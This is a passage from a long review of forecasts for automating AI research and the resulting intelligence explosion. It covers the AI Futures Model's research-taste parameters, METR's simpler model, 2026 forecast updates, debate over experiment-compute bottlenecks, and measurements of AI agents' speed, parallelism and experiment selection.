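One reader doubted that the scale works far beyond the human range. An AI three times as far above the median as the 99.9th percentile would have 3.7³, or about 50, times the taste of a median researcher, and the reader did not know whether anyone's research ideas could be that much better. The team replied that the model includes a limit on taste, so the gain per standard deviation shrinks at high levels. It also cited a survey of 12 people, whose estimates imply that a standard deviation near the top of the human range is worth about as much as one lower down (a ratio of 1.01 or 0.95, depending on the assumed number of researchers). The survey supports the scale for human researchers but can't show whether it holds beyond the human range. The team itself urged great caution about the survey results.

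The same reader objected to averaging, because a few top researchers choose directions for everyone else and so should count for more than their share of the headcount. The team agreed that another kind of average would be better but had run out of time. A fully realistic version would have to give each researcher and AI system its own budget of experiments. The current model also ignores the possibility that people and AI with different strengths choose better together. If a few people do set the direction, AI taste would add little until it rivalled theirs, when its contribution would suddenly become large.

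A deeper objection is that researchers learn taste by seeing how experiments turn out, so it isn't a general ability, and it goes out of date as the field moves on to larger models and new methods. Textbooks and interviews with experts could give AI a good start but wouldn't keep its taste current. In the model, AI taste depends only on effective compute, so running more experiments improves it only indirectly, through better software. If this objection is right, a shortage of experiment compute would also slow the growth of taste, and better taste would make up for less of that shortage than the equations imply. Faster coding would be somewhat more valuable, because it lets a company run more experiments, which would improve taste.

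Coding and research taste could be two ends of a single range, from small, well-defined tasks to large, open-ended ones, rather than separate skills. If so, an AI that could do every coding task, including projects lasting months, might already have most of the taste it needs, and the second stage would be short.

### METR's simpler model

METR's own forecast leaves taste out altogether. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from February, uses two equations:

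dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (log(CS) − log(E0)))

L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI does. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, E0 is the effective compute at which AI does half the tasks, and v is how quickly automation spreads as effective compute rises. The exponent α represents diminishing returns to labour.

As AI takes over tasks, people concentrate on the rest, so at 99% automation each remaining task gets 100 times as many people. The model assumes that AI is fast enough that it never delays the work, so the number of copies and their speed make no difference. Quality matters only in determining whether AI can do a task, as in Davidson's first model.

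Progress can still accelerate on fixed hardware. Far beyond E0, the human share of tasks falls in proportion to 1/S^v, so the growth rate of software varies as S^(αv−β) and rises if αv is larger than β. This condition has the same form as the one for a taste-only singularity, but here the acceleration comes from people concentrating on fewer and fewer tasks, whereas in the AI Futures Model it comes from the AI getting better at choosing experiments.

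METR's version has far fewer parameters to guess, and it doesn't need a time horizon for full automation. It is much less suited to the period after automation, because in the model some human work always remains and AI never becomes better than a person at any task. Its date of about 2032 for 99% automation therefore gives little information about how quickly superintelligence would follow.

### What changed in 2026

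The team updated its forecasts three times during 2026. Only the August update changed the structure of the model.

| Update | Parameters and data | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| April | New time-horizon data, a faster trend and a lower requirement for automated coding | No change |
| August | Faster growth in taste and a larger gap between top and median researchers | Two more ways to forecast automated coding, and explicit training runs |
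| November | Same ranges, but only runs that match a new estimate of AI's current contribution | No change |

The forecast changes in the AI Futures Project's April update, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), concerned coding, not research taste. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought that time horizons were doubling about every four months, compared with five and a half before. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought automated coding would require from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

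The next update, in August, added two alternatives to the time-horizon method. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and the other, which the AI Futures Project prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, or how much faster AI makes a company's software engineers. In a simplified version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that automated coding corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of around May 2028. All three methods produced similar dates, which the team found mildly encouraging, although the same people chose the parameters for each.

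The other structural change makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The August version requires the company to train a new model before it benefits from better software, whereas earlier versions let it benefit immediately. The idea came from research for *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project released in July. The change also lets the team estimate how limits on compute would slow development.

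Brendan Halstead, who published forecasts alongside Lifland and Kokotajlo, makes a further adjustment outside the model. In a quarter of his simulations, he sets a minimum takeoff length of six months, in case research involves sequential steps that the equations leave out.

Lifland also raised his taste slope from 2.1 to 2.3 and his ratio of top to median taste from 3.7 to 4 after seeing early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research. The table below shows what these values would imply for a taste-only singularity if his other parameters stayed at their December medians.

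| Forecaster | Taste slope | Top researcher's taste compared with the median | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 times | 120% |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 times | 107% |
| Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35 times | 92% |
| Kokotajlo, August | 3 | 4 times | 89% |

Lifland's small changes remove about two thirds of the slowdown. Halstead's and Kokotajlo's values would produce a singularity in the median case. All three use the same equations, and their estimates of the taste slope differ by less than a third, but they disagree about whether better taste alone would make progress accelerate.

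### The November update

In early November, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

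In the model's terms, if growing compute normally provides half of AI progress and AI hasn't sped that half up, software must be improving 2.4 times faster than normal for total progress to be 1.7 times faster. With the values used in the earlier table on coding, a coding uplift of 2 makes software improve only about 13% faster. To reach 2.4 times from coding alone, the company would need about 220 times as much coding labour. Either AI already helps with more than coding, or fast coding relieves the shortage of experiment compute far more than those values imply.

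Lifland and colleagues kept the model's existing parameter ranges and discarded every simulation that didn't match the new November estimate. In the median remaining run, AI already had the taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, and the superhuman AI researcher arrives in February 2027. That arrival moves later if the runs must also match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May, because AI's contribution then grows more slowly than in most runs that match only the November estimate.

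Keeping only the runs that match the new estimate is a weak way to use a model that has just made a large error. Those runs come from the edge of the model's range, and they reach the estimate through the old equations, which may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion. They also use simpler methods: extending the recent growth of research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, and extrapolating how much more productive staff say AI makes them gives mid-2028.

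All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive work before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

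The estimate behind the update is hard for outsiders to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR allows for a total speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary.

Even if the estimate is right, it is better evidence of when AI will automate research than of what happens afterwards. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the report strong evidence for earlier automation and moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. Recent gains in capability have produced more useful research labour than he expected, which in the AI Futures Model would suggest a higher m if the gains include taste. Some of the recent acceleration also came from progress being easier to make, for example through reinforcement learning, which would suggest a lower β. Either change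 would make a taste-only singularity more likely. But the more of the acceleration AI itself caused, the weaker the evidence that ideas have become easier to find.

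## Whether experiment compute cancels the gains from faster and more numerous researchers

Forecasters disagree about how much faster AI would improve if a company suddenly had far more researchers, each working far faster, but no more chips. No company has been in that position. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland instead ask how much progress a company would lose if its researchers became slower and fewer.

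### Three imaginary companies

The thought experiment compares three companies that use the same total amount of computation.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at the median of a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company that has hired quickly | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
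| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computation, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The differences in time represent differences in thinking speed. People who think 50 times more slowly do about a week's thinking in a year, so SlowCorp gets one week and enough chips to do a year's computation in that week. AutomatedCorp's staff think 50 times faster, so they get 50 years of thinking for the same amount of computation. Readers are supposed to ignore side effects, such as training runs that don't fit into a week.

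Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in at most a tenth of its year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so AutomatedCorp should make progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to be far slower than NormalCorp but AutomatedCorp to be only slightly faster has to explain why improving research labour beyond the level of today's staff adds little.

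These guesses are close to the factors that Davidson and Houlden's exponents give even with no change in quality, 11 for the first step and 23 for the second. Speed accounts for a factor of 7 in each step and the number of people for the rest. The thought experiment changes speed, the number of people and quality together, so it can't show which matters most.

### Whether losses and gains are symmetrical

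If AI companies have already balanced their spending on people and chips, losing researchers could hurt much more than gaining them helps. A farm would similarly lose most of its wheat with a hundredth of its usual water but gain little with a hundred times as much. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this applies to AI research, because both people and chips have remained useful while research compute has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom.

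A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objected that the largest training runs grew along with the supply of compute, so the number of experiments near that size did not grow. The commenter argued that if researchers had never run anything larger than AlexNet, extra compute might well have stopped helping. The commenter also doubted that any number of experiments on GPT-2-sized models could have produced reasoning models or tool use, since models that small aren't capable enough to learn them. One reply was that the company could aim for a smaller model. Training with 10^25 FLOP might mean giving up three orders of magnitude of compute, or about four years of algorithmic progress, but the company could then run many experiments close to full scale.

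Another reader pointed out that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher and would not know how to use them, because AI development has adapted to today's ratio of people to chips. If researchers had always been that scarce, training runs would finish in a day and companies would have automated much more of their experimental work. That version of SlowCorp would lose less than a factor of ten, so the symmetrical gain would be smaller too. Nobody can say how much smaller, because estimating it requires imagining a different history of the field.

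A third reader expected a tenfold speed-up to be more likely than a twentyfold one, because a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times. But even with a severe parallelization penalty (an exponent of 0.4), 50 times as many workers are worth as much as a fivefold increase in speed. That comes on top of the 50-fold increase from faster thinking, so duplicated effort removes only a modest part of the gain.

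### How a ceiling on progress arises

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights, it is

Y = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, each measured relative to its current level. As in the AI Futures Model, ρ determines how well labour and compute can replace each other. If ρ is above 0, enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If ρ is 0, every doubling of labour raises the pace by the same percentage, as in Davidson and Houlden's simple calculation. If ρ is below 0, research needs both inputs, and the scarcer one increasingly limits the pace.

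Suppose compute stays at 1 and labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero and the pace approaches

(½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)

The table shows this ceiling along with the gains from 30 times the speed and 30 times as many copies. It applies a parallelization penalty of 0.6 to the copies.

| ρ | Ceiling with unlimited labour | 30 times the speed | 30 times the copies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
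| 0 | None | 5.5 times | 2.8 times | 15 times |
| −0.15 | 102 times | 4.4 | 2.6 | 8.9 |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 4.1 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| −0.4 | 5.7 times | 3.2 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| −1 | 2 times | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

A shortage of compute makes speed and copies partly redundant. When ρ is 0, adding the copies to a company whose researchers are already fast makes progress 2.8 times faster. When ρ is −0.4, adding them makes progress only about a third faster, and when ρ is −1, it makes almost no difference.

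Davidson reports in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between about 2 and 100. Epoch AI had used an estimate of about −0.4 from US manufacturing to argue that a software intelligence explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient.

### Davidson's reasons for expecting a higher ceiling

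Davidson thinks these estimates are weak evidence about AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also mostly measure short-term effects. If a factory gets twice as many workers and no new machines, the workers get in each other's way at first, but over several years the company reorganises production to use them. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

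Economic estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones, which Davidson takes as a reason to raise ρ. The argument is stronger for smarter workers than for faster ones. A researcher who thinks ten times faster counts in the equation as ten times the labour, which avoids the parallelization penalty but not the ceiling.

Davidson's most direct argument is that the low ceilings are implausible. At a ρ of −0.4, even trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make software improve six times faster than it does today. Davidson talked to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, such as running smaller experiments, stopping bad ones early and optimising every part of the software. After those conversations, he finds any ceiling below 10 times implausible and has some doubts about one below 30. He also notes that AI can improve by several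 routes, and a company can choose whichever needs the least compute.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that the exact value matters little until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. It seems to matter sooner than that, because with 1,000 times the labour and no parallelization penalty, progress is 32 times faster at a ρ of 0 but only 10 times faster at −0.2. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow by five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware.

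One commenter gave Davidson another argument against a strongly negative ρ. A negative ρ caps what extra compute can achieve without extra labour, as well as what extra labour can achieve without extra compute. Since AlexNet, compute for experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude, and the number of researchers by only three or four. If ρ were far below 0, the shortage of researchers would by now have made extra chips nearly useless, yet companies keep buying them. Davidson found this convincing when the input is raw compute, but less so when it is the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, which has changed far less.

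Davidson replies to that version of the objection that researchers may be able to draw conclusions from ever smaller experiments. He also argues that training runs grew faster than the supply of chips over the past decade, so the number of near-frontier experiments probably fell, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. He is not confident that the number fell, however. A commenter pointed out that a company could have kept running the same number of experiments at a thousandth of full scale as its budget grew.

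### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, look for evidence in what AI companies buy. Computation has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If chips can easily replace people, companies should have responded by using far more research compute per employee. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. It is related to ρ by

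σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

so a σ below 1 means that there is a ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute. Using raw research compute as the input, they estimate a σ of 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. The estimate falls to −0.10 when they instead use the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

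The answers differ because they depend on which price is used for compute. The price of a unit of computation fell, while the price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Over the same years, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If compute was getting cheaper, that suggests it was replacing labor, while if it was getting more expensive, that suggests companies couldn't do without it.

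If the second estimate is right, labour alone can't sustain an explosion. Progress on fixed hardware would accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. In that case, a constant number of human researchers would be enough for progress to accelerate.

The second estimate has a serious weakness, though, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, so the estimate depends entirely on how staff numbers changed. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

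The first estimate also depends heavily on how compute prices are calculated. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu used a different method. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is just below the threshold of 1 and corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12 and a ceiling of roughly 300. The difference between 0.89 and 1 is within the margin of error.

Nobody has since produced a better estimate. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, called the 2025 findings inconclusive. They cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, which is very different from the assumed ratio of one to three. A different constant ratio wouldn't change either result, but any trend in the ratio would.

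Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare the teams' progress. AI agents could supply the labour more cheaply than people. It would cost companies even less to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also call the evidence mixed. They repeat the slow-company argument that progress would slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. But they think existing data rule out a software intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms wouldn't solve this problem by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the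 final training run by the same factor. This weakens Davidson's other argument that doubling algorithmic efficiency lets a company run twice as many experiments. The extra experiments help only if results at a fixed level of capability remain useful as frontier models improve.

Some recent models, including the one in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, leave out experiment compute. That paper's favourable estimates of the returns to research therefore apply only if compute doesn't limit research.

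### Amdahl's law and better experiments

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that stay slow limit how much the whole can speed up. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* applies this to the many activities in AI research, such as collecting data, designing evaluations and managing training runs. In the discussion of the post, its author imagines 200 such activities. If AI is little help with ten of them, and those ten make up at least 1% of the work, research can't become more than 100 times faster, which is well below the multiplier of 2,000 that AI 2027 eventually reaches.

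Greenblatt replied that this limit doesn't apply once there is a superhuman AI researcher, which by definition does the whole job at least as well as the best person and 30 times faster. Even if AI were only as good as people at the ten hardest activities, it would finish them in a thirtieth of the time, and the limit would rise from 100 to 3,000. The post's author agreed that the objection came mostly from misunderstanding the milestones. They still disagreed about how long AI would take to master the last few activities and how much it would speed up research before then.

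Faster researchers therefore overcome the bottleneck described by Amdahl's law wherever a worker is the slow part, but they don't shorten an experiment that takes a fixed amount of computation. If half of a project's time goes to running experiments one after another, infinitely fast researchers can only double its pace.

AI 2027 replies that AI could choose better experiments. In its example, an AI system selects experiments superhumanly well but is no faster than human researchers at implementing them, which takes up half of the researchers' time. Progress could still more than double because each experiment would be more useful. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that choosing experiments is an advanced skill, likely to arrive well after the ability to implement them, and that progress in AI research isn't simply the product of experiment selection and implementation.

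In the same discussion, Greenblatt estimated that much better taste and flawless implementation could make a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful. He thinks the best employee of an AI company is probably ten times better at using compute than the median employee. An AI system whose lead over the best employee was twice as large on a logarithmic scale would be 100 times better than that employee. This assumes that the returns to taste don't diminish beyond the human range.

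The reply only partly applies to speed and copies. Faster or more numerous researchers can plan and monitor experiments more carefully, which makes each experiment more valuable, but only up to the value of the best experiment that researchers of that quality can recognise. One reader of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* tentatively expects the returns to longer thinking about experiments to diminish quickly.

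In the production function, more speed and more copies bring the pace of progress closer to its ceiling but don't raise that ceiling. Higher quality can raise the ceiling only if it multiplies the value of each experiment, as research taste does in the AI Futures Model. If a model instead converts quality into extra workers, the ceiling stays the same. At a ρ of −0.4, software progress could then be at most 5.7 times as fast as today, however much quality improved.

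AI 2027 already allows for scarce compute when it reduces a thirtyfold gain in speed to a factor of 7, which it multiplies by 3 for copies to get 21. The table below recalculates the time from superhuman AI researcher to artificial superintelligence, replacing the 21 with the values from the production function and leaving every gain from quality unchanged. This simplified calculation doesn't appear in AI 2027.

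| Assumption about compute | Gain from speed and copies | Time to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's estimate | 21 times | 5.5 months |
| ρ = −0.2 | 7.5 times | 1.3 years |
| ρ = −0.4 | 4.3 times | 2.2 years |
| ρ = −1 | 2.0 times | nearly 5 years |

Even a severe compute bottleneck therefore delays superintelligence by years rather than decades, provided that research taste keeps multiplying the value of experiments as it improves far beyond the human range. If it doesn't, most of the forecast's later acceleration also disappears.

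Better researchers might also get more useful experiments from the same compute. Whitfill and Wu include a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments to large models. If researchers can extrapolate accurately from experiments at a thousandth of full scale, the compute for one full-sized experiment is enough for 1,000 useful ones. Whitfill and Wu hold this factor constant, which leaves out the possibility that AI systems learn to extrapolate better than people. Adding more copies with the same skill wouldn't obviously raise the factor.

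### What a cut in compute takes away

Greenblatt pointed out in a 2025 online discussion that after full automation, a company that loses chips runs fewer AI copies as well as fewer experiments, because both use the same chips. The remaining copies are the same model running at the same rate, so their serial speed and quality don't change.

Greenblatt estimates that a fivefold cut in compute would make algorithmic progress about half as fast with today's human researchers, but about 3.5 times slower after full automation. If experiments and labour each get an exponent of 0.5, running a fifth as many experiments slows progress by a factor of 2.2. Running a fifth as many AI copies slows it by a further factor of 1.5, assuming a parallelization penalty of 0.5. The combined slowdown is a factor of 3.3, which Greenblatt rounds up because he thinks experiments will matter more after automation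 and a shortage of chips might also reduce the AIs' speed somewhat. Over a longer period, a company with fewer chips would also train weaker models, so quality would eventually fall too.

Adding chips allows both more copies of the AI researchers and more experiments. Better software on the same chips can make the researchers faster, more capable and able to run on less compute, without increasing the number of frontier-sized experiments. The ceilings in the production function apply only when software improves on a fixed stock of chips.

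A company can still choose how to divide its chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share isn't public, but growth that large means it was at most 1%. If the share keeps growing at anything like that rate, running more copies will eventually leave noticeably less compute for experiments.

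## What has been measured about the speed, number and research skill of AI agents

The forecasts describe AI agents that can do all of a researcher's job, while today's agents do parts of it under human direction. AI companies and outside evaluators have begun to measure how long the agents take, how many run at once and how well they choose experiments.

### Time to finish a task

AI 2027's superhuman coder has to finish tasks 30 times faster than the best person at the company. The closest reports come from early testers of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. According to Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model*, one tester used it to complete, in less than a day, a 680,000-line code migration that could have taken an engineering team several weeks. That is roughly 20 or more times faster in calendar time. But the team's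 time is an estimate, Anthropic chose which testers' results to publish, and code migration is unusually repetitive work.

Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes another test, in which Opus 5.5 audited and fixed a 200,000-line codebase in under three hours. The older Opus 5 took more than 20 hours and used 2.5 times as many tokens. Using fewer tokens explains a factor of 2.5 in this nearly sevenfold speedup. The remaining factor of about 2.7 could come from writing tokens faster, waiting less for programs to run or splitting the work among several agents, since testers also found Opus 5.5 better at delegating. So even a large drop in task time doesn't show how fast a single copy works.

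The reported gains in research are smaller. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that coding agents at OpenAI have cut the time needed to test experimental tools from several days to one. Agents also have to wait for people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

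Experiments limit the gain further. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of research skill, allowed human experts and AI models up to 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours of calendar time per task. A researcher who used all of both would leave the chip idle for 80 hours, and infinitely fast thinking would remove only those 80 hours. An agent that met AI 2027's requirement, which leaves out time spent waiting for experiments, would therefore finish a project like this at most three times as fast, unless it also needed fewer experiments.

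### How many agents run at once

OpenAI measures its agents' work in agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of running time. Until June 2026, its research staff worked more hours than their agents did. By mid-August, the agents were running 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives a later figure of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5. That is about 46 hours, or about two agents per researcher running around the clock. The superhuman coder milestone in AI 2027 requires 30 agents per researcher.

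These figures show how many agents researchers use, which may be far fewer than the company's chips could run. Use also varies widely between researchers. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at busy times, and over a tenth ran at least 16. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, while the top tenth each used $23,000 or more.

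An hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's. A second *Research acceleration* report from OpenAI, published in November, estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview had reached four hours at the same success rate in early 2026. Naam concludes that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research. The comparison between March and October is less certain, because researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

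OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount in one question and 30% of its compute in another. With Davidson and Houlden's exponents, losing 40% of the people would slow software progress by 14%, and losing 30% of the compute would slow it by 16%. Both answers therefore imply that agents make research a little under 20% faster. The agreement is encouraging, but the staff were guessing about a hypothetical trade.

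### When more agents stop helping

Trammell proposed testing larger and larger groups of agents on one research problem, but no such test seems to have been published. The nearest evidence is METR's work on the "expenditure horizon", which compares what agents and people achieve as their budgets grow. The horizon is the budget at which the two would make equal progress, and people are better value only above it.

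The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, contributors have reduced the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two contributors and used an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each contribution. It concluded that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500.

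METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, over five days, to improve on the record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 improved the record most, by about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 improved it by about 1%. The competition's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

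The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Running an agent twice doesn't double the gain, even if the agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. Agents quickly pick the apples they can reach, so a second agent of the same kind finds few left. People are slower but can reach higher branches. In this picture, the number of copies determines how soon the agents run out of improvements they can find, and their quality determines how many they can find in total.

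The results fit this fairly well. More spending stopped helping the two oldest models early on. Newer models kept making progress into the thousands of dollars, but each further gain of the same size took roughly twice the spending. The pattern goes back to the first version of METR's research tests. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* found that agents based on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat human experts when both had two hours, but the experts gained more from extra time.

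The agents were also wasteful with compute. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, or $7,000 to $9,000 when a run used its full budget. The two contributors METR interviewed, who had set 25 records between them, had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips. METR attributes the waste mostly to its own setup, which gave each agent constant access to 32 chips.

The best agent, Opus 4.8, did not work faster than a person either. It reached its horizon a third of the way through its budget, with a gain of about 1.3%. If it spent money at a steady rate, that took about 40 hours, compared with 21 hours of human work.

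### Proofs and experiments

AI has advanced much faster in mathematics. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes giving open mathematical problems to successive models for more than a year. After OpenAI switched to a stronger base model, its models began solving the problems one after another. He thinks a similarly sudden change is plausible in AI research, though he notes that it relies more on experiments.

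That difference matters most for the value of extra copies. When agents write proofs in a formal language, a program can check each step reliably and with little compute. Thousands of copies can work on separate parts of a proof without competing for experiment compute. Ideas for training AI, however, have to be tested on chips, and the results are noisy. METR reran every claimed improvement on NanoGPT at least 40 times, and the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared. METR points out that the true effect of a new way to pretrain a frontier model may not be clear until a company has spent millions of dollars on training.

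Some AI research is easier to check. For example, a company can quickly measure whether a change makes a model cheaper to run. But agents also have to be able to write the code. At OpenAI, they complete only 25% of the tasks that involve writing code for running and serving models, compared with 79% of the tasks that involve monitoring training runs.

### Choosing experiments

TasteVal tests research taste separately from programming. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second agent, always based on Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who worked under the same conditions and couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for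 comparison.

The score is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a result and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Putting the recent trend into the AI Futures Model raises the chance of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88%, a calculation that Jaffe and Sherburn themselves call naive.

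The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly. Measured against the expert's result, it has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have therefore become much quicker to match an expert's result, but their ability to surpass it, which matters more for forecasts of superintelligence, hasn't improved as quickly.

TasteVal probably overstates how well the models would do in frontier research, because each task has a quick and reliable way to score results. Jaffe and Sherburn also ran a variant of four tasks in which they didn't tell the models how the work would be scored. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts didn't attempt this version. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling real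 improvements from noise. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

But an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, so a company could afford to give the model much more time to think. Jaffe and Sherburn tried this with Opus 5.0 by making it keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, and its cost rose by 53%. This is a rare direct test of whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of compute for experiments, as AI 2027 assumes when it estimates the value of extra workers. The gain is modest and could be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18.

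A company could also spend the savings on more copies, but each new attempt needs its own experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn assume that chip time costs $2.50 an hour, so 40 hours costs $100. That is about 1% of the cost of an expert's attempt but more than a third of the cost of an attempt by Opus 5.5. As AI makes research labour cheaper, experiments become a larger share of the cost.

### New ideas and the choice of problems

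Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models had original ideas. They had Claude Fable 5.0 classify 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. It found none with a component that wasn't already in the literature. Most of the better submissions combined known methods.

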